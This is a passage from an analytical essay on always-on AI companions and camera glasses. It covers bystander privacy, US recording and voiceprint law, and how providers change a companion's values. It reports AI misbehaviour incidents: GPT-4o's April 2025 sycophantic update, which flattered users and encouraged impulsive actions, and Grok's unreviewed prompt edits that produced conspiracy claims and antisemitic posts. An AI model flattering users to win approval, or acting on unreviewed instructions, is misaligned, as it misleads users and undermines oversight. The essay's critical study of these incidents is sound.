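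Wang and colleagues found that wearers who were more familiar with the glasses worried less about bystanders, but bystanders were about equally worried however familiar they were with them. The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show whether bystanders would get used to the glasses over years of exposure. Still, it suggests that the people who design and review these devices, who wear them most, are poor judges of how bystanders feel.

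### What Bee and Friend pick up about other people

Companions go further than cameras by turning what they record into facts about named people. Siegler gave Amazon's Bee only a sample of his own voice during setup, but it still inferred the names of his family members and, eventually, what they wanted and needed. He found this impressive and a bit creepy.

He does not explain how Bee did it. The software probably either matched voices from one conversation to the next or relied on the words alone, since family members often use each other's names and mention who is whose mother. The difference matters legally, as we will see, but either way Bee associates facts with the relatives' names in an account that belongs to somebody else.

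*I tried the viral AI 'Friend' necklace everyone's talking about* (Roytburg, 2025) describes a smaller example. While Roytburg and a friend were talking about the friend's job, her pendant texted her a comment on the trouble with "this manager and VP". The friend had confided in Roytburg, and the manager and vice president were not there. The pendant also misheard a great deal, caught only fragments of an important phone call, and once forgot Roytburg's name. A wearer can correct such errors, but a bystander like the brother could not correct a note that wrongly said he was drinking.

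The graffiti on Friend's subway posters is harder to interpret. The company put up 11,000 posters in 2025, and its founder, Avi Schiffmann, told Roytburg that he had left white space on them to invite graffiti. Some slogans, such as "Get real friends", were about loneliness, not privacy, and only about 1,000 pendants had shipped, so most of the people writing on the posters had probably never sat next to one. The white pendant is visible, which gives bystanders a chance to ask about it, and three strangers stopped Roytburg in public to ask about hers.

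### Meta's glasses and the people they film

Meta's camera glasses offer the longest record of how a large company treats bystanders, because Meta has sold them since 2021 and millions of people use them. They are not always-on companions, since the wearer starts each photo or video with a button or a spoken command.

The main protection for bystanders is a white light on the front of Meta's glasses. According to Meta (2026), it blinks whenever the glasses capture a photo or video for the wearer's gallery, and it has no off switch. Since the second generation, covering the light has disabled the camera. In July 2026 Meta extended this to damaged or destroyed lights and said it was removing advertisements for tampering services. Critics complain that people don't recognize the light or can't see it in daylight (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*).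 YAC News' *Meta glasses used to film women and girls without consent* (2026) lists police cases over secret filming in France, Spain, South Korea, Japan and the United States.

A light can at best show that the camera is on, and it has stayed the same while Meta has changed what it does with the recordings. MacRumors' *Meta Now Collects More Data From Ray-Bans to Bolster AI* (2025) quotes an email Meta sent owners in April 2025 about new defaults. The AI features could now use the camera unless the owner turned off the "Hey Meta" command, and Meta would store voice recordings, which owners could not opt out of beforehand. Meta could keep them for up to a year, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Updates Smart Glasses Policy to Expand AI Data Collection* (2025). Laptop Mag's *The best smart glasses you can buy just got a lot creepier* noted that they included recordings started by accident. Meta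 said it did not train AI on photos unless owners shared them with its AI or another online service.

In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, published interviews with workers in Nairobi who labeled footage from Ray-Ban Meta glasses to help train Meta's AI. The workers had seen people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. Daring Fireball's *Low-Wage Contractors in Kenya See What Users See* (2026) quotes a passage in which one worker doubted that the people in the videos knew, "because if they knew they wouldn't be recording." According to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026), Meta ended its contract with the workers' employer, Sama, within two months. The practice continued, since Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote in July that contractors may review what users share with Meta AI, after filtering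 to remove identifying details.

Buyers of Meta's glasses sued the company in federal court in California in March. On 31 August their lawyers added people to the suit who had never bought or worn the glasses. The new complaint's central argument, quoted in *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026), is that a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to the recording still has not consented to storage, AI use or inspection by workers overseas, because Meta never disclosed these to bystanders. In terms of contextual integrity, the bystander agreed to one flow of information, to the wearer, and Meta created several more. Meta denies the allegations and says it will fight them.

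More than 70 people, some of them recorded by Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, have sued the company (The News International, 2026, *Meta faces lawsuit over Ray-Ban glasses and privacy concerns*). *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land* (Sellers, 2026) describes a 230-page complaint that combines wiretapping claims with a claim that the product itself is defective. On 29 October, US senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey opened an inquiry. In a letter to Meta, they accuse the company of identifying the risks to bystanders before the 2021 launch and going ahead anyway (Yildirim, 2026, *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'*). They gave Meta until 25 November to answer (Mangalam, 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*). So far these are accusations and questions, and they don't establish what a company owes the people its customers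 record.

### Recording law at the dinner table

American law on recording conversations predates these devices. The federal Wiretap Act lets anyone in a conversation record it, or consent to someone else recording it, without telling the others. The main exception is recording in order to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Most states, including New York, also require only one party's consent. About a dozen, including California, require everyone's consent, usually for conversations that people reasonably expect to be private.

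If the dinner takes place in New York, the recording is probably lawful even if the brother objects, because the wearer is part of the conversation and has agreed to the recording. That changes if the wearer goes out to take a call and leaves the pendant on the table while the brother and their mother keep talking, because neither of them has consented. The wearer might still escape liability if they left the pendant there by accident, since these laws generally punish only intentional recording. A companion that sits in the living room all day would routinely record conversations in which nobody has consented.

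In California, recording the same dinner puts the wearer at legal risk from the start. The state's penal code forbids recording a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone in it, and the brother could sue for $5,000 per violation or three times his losses, whichever is greater. He would have to show that he reasonably expected nobody to record him. That should be easy at a family table today, but harder if he could see the pendant and knew what it did. If such pendants become common, the law will protect people less, because they will find it harder to show that they reasonably expected not to be recorded.

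It is less certain whether he could also sue the provider. In cases about website chats and customer calls, California courts have disagreed on whether a software vendor is a separate listener or merely a tool of the person who uses it, like a tape recorder. Some judges ask whether the vendor is able to use the words for its own purposes, and a provider that can train its models on dinner conversations seems to meet that test for a listener. It is also not entirely clear what counts as a recording. Siegler notes that Bee's account of his talk with a bartender was a summary and not a recording, and he was unsure whether it was legal. A device that converts speech to text and discards the sound has still captured the conversation, but lawmakers wrote many of these statutes with tape in mind.

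One-party and all-party consent laws both deal mainly with the moment of capture. They set one transmission principle, consent, and mostly don't regulate the other parameters. Once a recording is lawful, recording law places few limits on how long the provider keeps it, what the provider infers from it, or whether the provider later uses the remark for something else. Neither rule protects the brother's boss, because he wasn't in the conversation.

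### Where voiceprint law helps

A voiceprint is a set of measurements, computed from someone's speech, that can identify the speaker. Illinois has regulated voiceprints since 2008 under its Biometric Information Privacy Act. Before collecting a voiceprint, a company must tell the person in writing why it is collecting it and how long it will keep it, and get a written release. The company can't sell the voiceprint, and must delete it when the purpose is fulfilled or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose.

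The act protects anyone whose voiceprint a company collects, customer or not. If the family eats in Chicago and the pendant stores a pattern of the brother's voice to label him next Sunday, the provider needs a release from him. The wearer can't sign for him. Roytburg found that a "biometric data consent" clause in Friend's terms covered collecting audio, video and voice data and using them to train AI. Schiffmann told her that he had no plans to use the data for training. Her acceptance of the clause could not bind the friend with the difficult manager, whatever the company's plans. Texas also requires notice and consent for voiceprints, but only its attorney general can enforce the law.

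Voiceprint law therefore fills two of the gaps, because it covers non-customers and makes the company commit to a purpose. But it doesn't protect the information revealed in a conversation. If Bee recognized Siegler's relatives only from the names they used, it may not have made voiceprints of them, and the law would not apply. Nor would the law cover the line in the wearer's account saying that the brother has relapsed, which is far more sensitive than the sound of his voice.

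### Remedies at the table

The law leaves much uncovered, so bystanders' privacy depends a good deal on design and manners. Wang and colleagues explained to people how the recording lights on camera glasses work, then asked whether the lights were enough warning and which other warnings they would like.

| | Bystanders | Wearers |
|---|---|---|
| Consider the light sufficient | 41.3% | 35.3% |
| Want a sound | 71.7% | 58.6% |
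| Want a stronger visual signal | 60.8% | 47.4% |
| Want a notification on nearby phones | 41.3% | 24.6% |
| Want the wearer to tell people | 34.5% | 59.7% |

Even people who would wear these devices think poorly of recording lights, mostly because the lights are small, hard to see in bright places, easy to block and meaningless to anyone who hasn't learned about them. Lights suit companions even less, because a light is informative when it is usually off, and on a pendant that listens all day it would stay lit. In interviews about twelve possible protections, one experienced user of camera glasses also asked, "What's the point of awareness? I know, but can I stop it?"

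Spoken notice addresses that better, since a person who hears "my pendant is on" can reply "please take it off". In states that require everyone's consent, continuing to talk after a clear warning usually also counts as consent. The table shows that wearers like this remedy much more than bystanders do, perhaps partly because it leaves the bystander to object, which is awkward. Objecting is harder still for the brother, because asking his sibling to remove the pendant before he speaks reveals that he has something to say.

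A third remedy is for the companion to discard unknown voices. The software would compute a pattern for each stretch of speech, compare it with the wearer's stored voiceprint and delete whatever doesn't match. This needs no effort from the brother, and it protects him better if it happens before anything leaves the device. But the companion still keeps his secret if the wearer repeats it, as in "You're drinking again? Since when?" And to remember which people have refused, a companion has to store something that identifies them. Denning and colleagues warned of a similar problem with faces in 2014: recognizing people in order to blur them could leak as much private information as it protected. Providers also have little reason to adopt the remedy, since Bee impressed Siegler by learning about other people.

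The experts and users whom Wang and colleagues interviewed rated automatic shutdown in sensitive places highest of the twelve protections. This protection works well for changing rooms. When the Indiana students controlled the camera themselves, they also paused it mostly because of where they were. Bathrooms and places that ban recording accounted for about 70% of their pauses, and not wanting to photograph somebody nearby for only about 5%. People follow rules about places fairly readily but are less likely to notice that an ordinary moment has become private.

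Lists of sensitive places don't include dining rooms, and satellite positioning can't distinguish one floor of a building from another, or a confession from a chat about football. Denning and colleagues proposed attaching rules to the occasion rather than the room. Their example was an auditorium that might host a children's play one evening and an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting the next. For the family, this would mean agreeing in advance that pendants come off at dinner, much as the sorority houses decided about the camera. Of all these remedies, this one protects the brother best, because he doesn't have to ask for privacy when he wants to talk. But it depends entirely on the wearer's cooperation, and many families will never discuss such a rule.

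### The comparison with phones

Many people doubt that any of this is new, since phones already record everyone. Ten of the people Denning and colleagues interviewed thought recording with glasses was similar to recording with a phone, and several said they expected cameras in public. Anyone at the dinner could secretly record the brother on a phone, so a sibling who wants evidence against him doesn't need a pendant.

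The objection is stronger on the street than in a home. A lawyer in the same study accepted the cameras on every Seattle street corner partly because "it's not like you're in a house." At home, being able to record someone has never implied permission to do it. The brother would have every right to be angry if he found out that his sibling had secretly recorded him on a phone, so the comparison doesn't justify recording him with the pendant.

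Phones and AI companions also differ when nobody means any harm. A phone normally records a conversation only if somebody chooses to record it, while a companion records by default. A phone recording is usually a file that somebody has to play back, but a companion extracts details, such as someone's relapse, stores them and may bring them up later. If phones and watches start to work this way, they will raise the same problem. Siegler thinks an upcoming Apple Watch feature sounds very similar to Bee.

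### When the purpose changes

Suppose the brother knows all about the pendant. In March he hears that it helps his sibling remember birthdays and phone calls, and he says he doesn't mind. In June the provider changes it to encourage wearers to keep their distance from relatives who drink. The wearer may get an email about the update, but the brother isn't notified, and the pendant looks the same.

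Meta's 2025 email followed this pattern, since it went to the owners of the glasses and not to the people around them. A signal that bystanders have learned to read can also become unreliable. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Meta was testing glasses that would record sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds, and that executives had discussed leaving the recording light off while the glasses did this. Quiroz-Gutierrez, who relays the report, adds that the plans could change and that Meta would not store the raw footage or audio. If Meta went ahead, bystanders who had learned to look for the light would wrongly conclude that the glasses weren't recording.

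To tell bystanders about a change, a provider would first have to find out who they are and how to reach them. For the brother, that would mean linking his voice, recorded at someone else's table, to a name and an address, which is more than he agreed to in March.

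## How a provider changes a companion's values

The June update that makes the pendant encourage wearers to distance themselves from relatives who drink could be one sentence added to a text file or the result of months of training. The pendant looks the same to the wearer either way, but the method determines how fast the change arrives, who can notice it and whether the provider can reverse it.

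### Values as patterns of behavior

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. One odd answer is therefore weak evidence about a companion's values, and how often it gives each kind of advice in similar situations is better evidence. Suppose the pendant recommends ringing the brother in 70% of conversations about his drinking before the update and in 50% afterwards. By the usual statistical standards, an observer would need about 90 test conversations before the update and 90 after to detect the difference reliably. The provider can run that many in minutes, while the wearer may bring up the subject a few times a month.

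Such a shift counts as a retuning only if the provider causes it, whether on purpose or by accident. A wearer who tells the companion to be blunter has changed a setting, and knows who changed it. OpenAI's ChatGPT accepts such requests as "custom instructions", though OpenAI still decides how much they can override. Owners of new Friend pendants have less control, because each pendant gets a random voice and personality at setup and owners can't change either, according to The Gadgeteer's *Friend AI Pendant Gets a Voice, and the Price Jumps to $249* (2026).

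A companion can also drift when the provider changes nothing. As its memory fills with the wearer's complaints about the brother, its advice about him may become harsher. For *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people in close relationships with chatbots. Some said the chatbot's personality emerged over time or mirrored their own. A wearer sees only the combined result of drift and retuning, and can't easily tell which changed the advice.

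Security fixes normally don't change a companion's advice. For example, closing a hole that let strangers read transcripts doesn't affect what the pendant recommends. But a new filter against malicious instructions hidden in emails might also stop the pendant from discussing the brother's message about rehab. That would be a retuning, even if the provider described it as a security fix in the release notes.

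### Seven means of retuning

The simplest way for a provider to change a companion's values is to edit the system prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. If the provider adds a sentence such as "encourage the user to limit contact with relatives who misuse alcohol", the instruction applies to every pendant from its next reply.

Further training changes the weights themselves. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's model first learns from examples of ideal responses. It then writes its own responses, which the training process scores on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The model becomes more likely to produce high-scoring responses, so the result depends on which signals the provider chooses and how much each one counts. For example, if wearers more often give a thumbs-up to advice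 that spares them a difficult phone call, a reward based on those ratings can push the pendant toward recommending distance from a brother who drinks, even if nobody at the provider has an opinion on the subject.

A provider can also replace the model while keeping the companion's name, voice and memory. The new model works from the old memories but has learned different tendencies. Providers that license a model don't always choose when it is replaced. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) mentions a cutoff at the chat service Janitor AI that resulted from an outside supplier's terms.

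Rules about what a companion stores indirectly affect its advice. If the software stores health problems but not good news, a companion pendant will retrieve the relapse of a user's brother but not the three months he has been sober since. In an experiment, the companion app Chai limited the chat history users could see to the last 14 days, and users objected that they could no longer return to older conversations.

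Filters block or rewrite particular messages, while routing sends a conversation to one model or another depending on its content. Do and colleagues describe how ChatGPT began to redirect some sensitive conversations, especially those about emotional distress, to models that reason for longer. A companion with such a router may use one model to plan a birthday party and another to discuss a relapse. Routers can also fail. In a message about the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that a broken switch between models had made it seem "way dumber" for part of a day (reposted in Willison, 2025).

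Paid content changes a companion's values if payment affects what the companion recommends, but an advertisement displayed beside a reply doesn't. OpenAI introduced advertisements to ChatGPT's Free and Go plans in February 2026, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026). A pendant with a speaker and no screen can't display an advertisement, so it would probably read one aloud in the same voice it uses for advice. None of the incidents below involved paid recommendations.

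Finally, the provider can change the rules for when the companion speaks unprompted. A pendant that mentions the brother every Sunday influences the wearer more than one that waits for a question, even if both would give the same answer. Friend's pendant comments without being asked. Futurism reports that Friend's founder, Avi Schiffmann, deliberately made the first version moody because he considered moodiness more engaging.

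| Means | How fast it acts | Who can notice | Whether the provider can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | From the next reply | Staff; users if the provider publishes the prompt or the effect is blatant | Yes, within minutes |
| Further training | Weeks or months to prepare, days to release | Staff who test for that behavior; regular users if the change is large | Yes, if it kept the old weights |
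| Replacement of the model | On release day | Most regular users, because the style changes too | Yes, while it can still run the old model |
| Rules for memory | From the next conversation, or gradually | A wearer who inspects the stored memories | The rule, yes; deleted memories, no |
| Filters and routing | From the next message | Users who meet a refusal or a sudden change of tone | Yes, within minutes |
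| Paid content | From the next reply | Anyone, if the provider labels it; otherwise mostly staff | Yes, subject to its contracts |
| Rules for unprompted speech | The same day | Wearers, who will notice extra messages more easily than missing ones | Yes, within minutes |

The brother can't notice any of these changes because he doesn't see the pendant's advice. The last column also covers only the software. If the wearer stopped calling him in June, restoring the old prompt in July won't undo that.

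### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

Replika is a companion app with more than 30 million registered users. In February 2023 its maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play without notice. Earlier that month, Italy's data protection authority had ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risks to children. The companions remained available but no longer responded in kind to erotic messages.

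Luka had removed one type of conversation, but many users felt they had lost their companion. Research summarized by Do and colleagues found that users perceived a break in the companion's identity, mourned the loss and showed signs of worse mental health. In March, Luka let people who had joined before February switch back to the earlier version. Its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, acknowledged that for many of them the companion's personality had disappeared along with those conversations. New users did not get this option, so the app's values now depended partly on when a person had signed up.

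### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it markedly more sycophantic. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, sometimes by exploiting quirks in the judgment of the people who rate a model's answers. OpenAI said the updated model validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. A companion running on that model might have told a wearer who was furious with their brother that the anger was justified and that it was time to cut him off.

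OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In some cases, the model's memory of the user made the flattery worse. In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed focusing too much on short-term feedback.

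OpenAI's automated tests of the update seemed to show good results, but none of those it used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it. The company expected the effect to be subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, then spent about 24 hours from Monday restoring the previous weights. This was a fast response, but it depended on the flattery being strong enough for people to notice within two days. A milder version might have lasted much longer. The test users' approval didn't expose the fault, because the fault was that the model pleased people too much.

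OpenAI then promised to announce even subtle updates and to treat personality problems as a reason to block a release. It also disclosed that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, about one every ten weeks.

### The removal of GPT-4o and what followed

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without a transition period. According to the release notes Willison quotes, existing conversations with GPT-4o would open in GPT-5 automatically. A person who had confided in GPT-4o the evening before could continue the same conversation with GPT-5.

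After many complaints, Altman announced the next day that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o. The following week, OpenAI made it a standard option for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed it again, VentureBeat reports. Free users did not get it back. OpenAI was also retuning its replacement, GPT-5, which Altman wanted to be warmer but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o," according to Engadget's *You can pick ChatGPT's older AI models again* (2025).

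OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, which gave users 15 days' notice. It cited low use, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) gives the figure as 0.1% of users on any given day. That share was bound to be low because most users were on the free plan and couldn't choose the model, and at ChatGPT's size it could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. Business and education customers kept GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, OpenAI says, and software developers could still access it after February. In May, OpenAI announced that it would retire two other models, giving users 30 days' notice for one and 90 for the other.

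### The changes to Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users discovered that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive replied that an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, bypassing its review process. It promised to publish the prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

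In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI apologized and blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours. Old code had added instructions to the model's input, including one to not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and another to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. xAI said the underlying language model was not at fault. If so, the same weights produced ordinary or hateful answers depending on a few lines of text.

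The incidents in February and May also show that one employee with access to the prompt can change how a product behaves for everyone who uses it, even if the company never decided to. People caught these changes quickly because Grok answers in public, where thousands of readers can compare its replies. A pendant speaks to one wearer, who has no way of knowing whether other pendants changed on the same night.

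### Thirty disruptions on nineteen platforms

Do and colleagues searched for news of changes at 79 popular apps that people could use for companionship, and also searched for services that had already closed. They found 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. They counted a change as a disruption if it came from the platform, affected people who already had a relationship with an AI companion, and appeared in official statements or news coverage. If people still had access to the companion, the change also had to have drawn documented complaints.

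| Type of disruption | Events | Example | Events that removed or restricted something the relationship relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal or shutdown | 11 | The companion app Soulmate closes | 11 |
| Less time, fewer messages or shorter history | 7 | Chai shows only 14 days of chat | 4 |
| Narrower range of permitted conversation | 5 | Character.AI restricts romantic chats for teenagers | 5 |
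| Change to the underlying model | 4 | The April 2025 GPT-4o update | 1 |
| Loss of one way to reach the companion | 2 | SpicyChat disappears from Apple's app store | 0 |
| Removal of a feature | 1 | Replika ends erotic role-play | 1 |

The last column shows what the researchers call relational discontinuity, one of the study's four dimensions of risk. On the other three dimensions, 9 of the 30 disruptions directly affected an especially vulnerable group, such as children. Platforms failed to explain 20 of the disruptions adequately beforehand, and for 22 they offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep the old model for a while.

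To estimate the effects, they collected about 7.1 million posts and comments from Reddit communities devoted to the platforms, from 90 days before each disruption to 14 days after it. Only 19 of the 30 events had enough data and a clear date. Software classified each post for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, and a word list measured the emotional tone of language about grief. For each measure, the statistical model has roughly this form:

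expected level on day t = α + βt + λx(t) + D(t)(θ + ψt)

Here α is the community's usual level and β is its trend before the disruption. x(t) is the same measure in three unaffected Reddit communities, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. Including it helps remove the influence of outside events. D(t) is 0 before the disruption and 1 from the day it starts. θ is the immediate jump, and ψ is the change in the daily trend afterwards. The researchers fitted all 19 events together and let θ and ψ vary with the four dimensions of risk.

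After an average disruption, the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by 10.1%, stress by 5.8% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. These are relative increases, so if 2% of posts had expressed anxiety before, about 2.2% would afterwards. The 95% interval for suicidal thoughts includes no change. Stress then declined by about 0.4% a day relative to the earlier trend, which would cancel nearly all of its increase within the two weeks.

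The kind of disruption mattered more. When a platform removed or restricted something the relationship relied on, the jump in the odds of suicidal expression was 46% larger than at other disruptions, and the jump in loneliness was 35% larger. When the platform offered no practical help, the jump in loneliness was 49% larger. Poor communication made no clear difference at first but was associated with a later rise in depression. However, language about grief was more positive after the disruptions that damaged relationships most. People may have been remembering their companions fondly, but the study can't show that.

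The researchers acknowledge several limits. They measured language on Reddit, not anyone's health, and keen users are probably overrepresented there. A rise in distress could also mean that unhappy people posted more while contented ones stayed away. The software, which recognizes suicidal language by word patterns, may have misclassified complaints that a company had "killed" a companion. And because most events less severe than a loss of access were included only if they had drawn complaints, the averages describe unpopular changes rather than typical ones.

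That selection is the most serious limit for retuning, because a change in advice that users enjoy or fail to notice would never enter the sample. The risk dimensions can also understate such a change. Do and colleagues rated the sycophantic GPT-4o update low on relational discontinuity because users kept the same model and features. By that standard, the June update to the pendant would also rate low, because it removes nothing and changes only what the wearer hears about the brother.

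### What companion users say about updates

People with AI partners often discuss model updates. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) analyzed the 1,506 top-ranked posts in a Reddit community of that name. Coping with model updates and loss was one of six main themes. Lee and colleagues later gathered nearly 42,000 posts and comments from the same community, and a third of the discussion was about reactions to model changes and ways of dealing with them.

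Lee and colleagues found that the mood in the communities they studied had been improving slowly before GPT-5 arrived and declined slowly afterwards, with little sudden change on the day itself. Do and colleagues found almost the reverse across many platforms, with a sudden change followed by some recovery. The studies measured different things over different periods, and Lee and colleagues had no unaffected communities for comparison, so the slow decline they found could have other causes.

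The interviews and a survey of 43 people help explain why updates upset people. Users generally blamed the company rather than the companion. They described the companion as "censored" or "lobotomized", as if its real character were still there behind the restrictions. Many tried to recover it by writing new instructions, keeping documents of shared memories or moving it to another company's model. People who think this way at least recognize that a company is shaping what they hear. But they are unusually attentive users who compare experiences in online groups, and a wearer who sees the pendant as a reminder tool might not notice a change.

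Reactions weren't uniformly negative. One respondent was pleased that a companion running on GPT-5 was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

### The case for retuning

OpenAI ended the harm from its April update by retuning the model twice in two days, and xAI corrected Grok by revising its earlier change. If a provider discovers that its pendant has been advising wearers to help relatives hide their drinking from doctors, the provider should be able to stop this the same night. A pinned version, which stays fixed until the user agrees to replace it, would keep giving that advice.

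Do and colleagues attribute half of the disruptions they found to safety or regulation. Character.AI, for example, limited under-18s to two hours of conversation a day and then ended their open-ended chats. It did so after legal and regulatory pressure that followed the suicide of a 14-year-old user. Some teenagers found the loss very distressing. Their distress is a reason to provide support during the change, but it doesn't show that the company should have left the chats open.

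The category also includes characters that Character.AI deleted because of copyright claims, and changes that app stores demanded. A company can be sincere but mistaken in believing that a change makes its product safer. The case for retuning is strongest when the provider can name the harmful behavior, show that the change reduces it, and leave the rest of the companion's advice unchanged. Replika's experience suggests that leaving the rest unchanged is difficult.

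### Friend's pledge

Friend takes nearly the opposite position. The company promises on its website not to give any companion an update "intended to erase its identity or fundamentally change who they have become" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *Friend Is Back With a New AI Pendant*). The promise follows a passage about the "grand unknowingness" of how digital friends feel and think, so it seems to be made more for the companion's sake than for the wearer's.

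Friend has since changed its models. As first announced, the pendant ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5, according to The Teenager Today. The second version uses newer models, which The Gadgeteer identifies as Google's Gemini, while other coverage of the launch names OpenAI's. This doesn't prove that Friend has broken its promise, because a new pendant with a new personality is a different companion, and it isn't clear whether Friend moved existing companions to another model. But Friend depends on other companies' models, and those companies retire them, so it will probably have to replace a companion's model to keep it going for years.

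The wording allows that. An update "intended" to improve the companion could change its personality by accident, as OpenAI's did, without breaking the promise. "Fundamentally" is also vague, and Friend would decide what counts. If identity means the name, voice and memories, a companion could keep all of them and still start advising its wearer to keep their distance from a brother who drinks. Friend also limits memory to 30 days for wearers who don't subscribe, which removes part of what the companion has become without any update.

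If read strictly, Friend's pledge not to make fundamental changes to a companion could also prevent the company from correcting harmful behavior. Suppose that, over a year of angry evenings, a pendant gradually starts encouraging its wearer's worst ideas about their brother. Correcting this might well require a fundamental change.

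## Whether a change of values makes an old flow of information wrong

Changing a companion's values doesn't move any data. Suppose that in March the provider stores a line saying that the wearer's brother has relapsed. After an update in June, the line is still in the same account on the same server, but the provider now uses it to argue that the wearer should keep away from the brother. Contextual integrity judges movements of information, so it doesn't obviously apply to the update. Whether the new use violates the brother's privacy depends partly on who originally received his words.

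### Recipient, channel or sender

People who talk to a device often treat it as the listener. *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of five people aged 62 to 85 who lived alone in New York and had used an Amazon Echo Show for at least five weeks. The researchers wrote recipients, types of data and conditions on cards, and the participants judged which combinations were appropriate. One woman had decorated her Echo with white stones, wished it good morning and good night nearly every day, and said she probably trusted it more than many people. All five would share their health questionnaire answers with a doctor, but none would share them with Amazon's staff. Most, however, knew Amazon as a company that sells and delivers goods, and did not connect it with the Echo's voice.

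After debating the question, the researchers classified the device as a communication medium, like a telephone. In their view, the woman's trust rested on a misconception, because the real recipient is the company that runs the device or the developer of an app on it. They add that listing the device as a sender would be inconsistent with contextual integrity, which defines actors by their roles and capacities.

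The telephone comparison fits an Echo from the time of these interviews, during the Covid-19 pandemic, better than it fits a pendant. A telephone company doesn't summarize a call, keep the summary and call back later with advice. Register and colleagues suggest instead that AI agents may be new kinds of actor, because they have unfamiliar capacities and fill familiar roles in new ways. This view captures what the telephone comparison misses, but it makes the company easier to overlook. Nissenbaum sat on an opening panel about AI agents at the 2026 symposium on contextual integrity. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report that a recurring theme there was that the word "agent" can obscure who is acting, whose interests they serve and where the data goes.

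The most workable answer, which draws on both views, is that the provider is the recipient and the companion's behavior determines what kind of recipient it is. When the brother speaks at dinner, the provider receives his words as, say, a keeper of the wearer's memories. When the pendant mentions him on Thursday, the provider is the sender and the wearer is the recipient. A companion that runs entirely on the wearer's phone fits this account less well, because its provider receives nothing but can still change what the phone does with the information it stores.

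### The argument from roles

The following argument is a reconstruction. Parts of it appear in the literature on contextual integrity, but none of the authors discussed here states the whole:

1. Whether a flow of information is appropriate depends partly on the role in which the recipient acts.
2. A companion's values and its provider's aims partly fix that role.
3. A retuning can change the role while the data stays where it is.
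4. So a provider that received information appropriately can come to hold it inappropriately, with no new transmission.

The claim about roles is standard. A woman may tell her doctor how much she drinks and reasonably refuse to tell him if he interviews her for a job. The claim about values is more contentious, but an example from Register and colleagues supports it. Patients may confide in a psychotherapist partly because the therapist can empathize, so confiding in a machine that can't empathize departs from the norm even if the machine discloses nothing. If a lack of empathy can breach the norm, a standing instruction to sell something or to urge users to cut people off probably can too. The changes to Grok and GPT-4o showed that a provider can alter a model's conduct within hours without changing what it has stored.

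The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that norms govern keeping information as well as receiving it. Confidences work this way, since a person who accepts a secret takes on a lasting duty. In 2015 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld an order that a photographer delete intimate pictures of a former partner. The court reasoned that her consent to his having them ended with the relationship, so he had to delete them even though there had been no new transfer of the pictures.

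*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) applies a related rule, under which a change in even one of the five parameters makes a different flow that needs its own justification. In the cases it examines, the recipient changes because an AI company reports a user's conversation to the authorities. The argument from roles applies the same rule when the recipient keeps the information but its role changes.

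### One transcript under two system prompts

Two pendants could send identical transcripts of the dinner to the same provider while following different system prompts, one to help the wearer stay close to family and the other to encourage distance from relatives who misuse alcohol.

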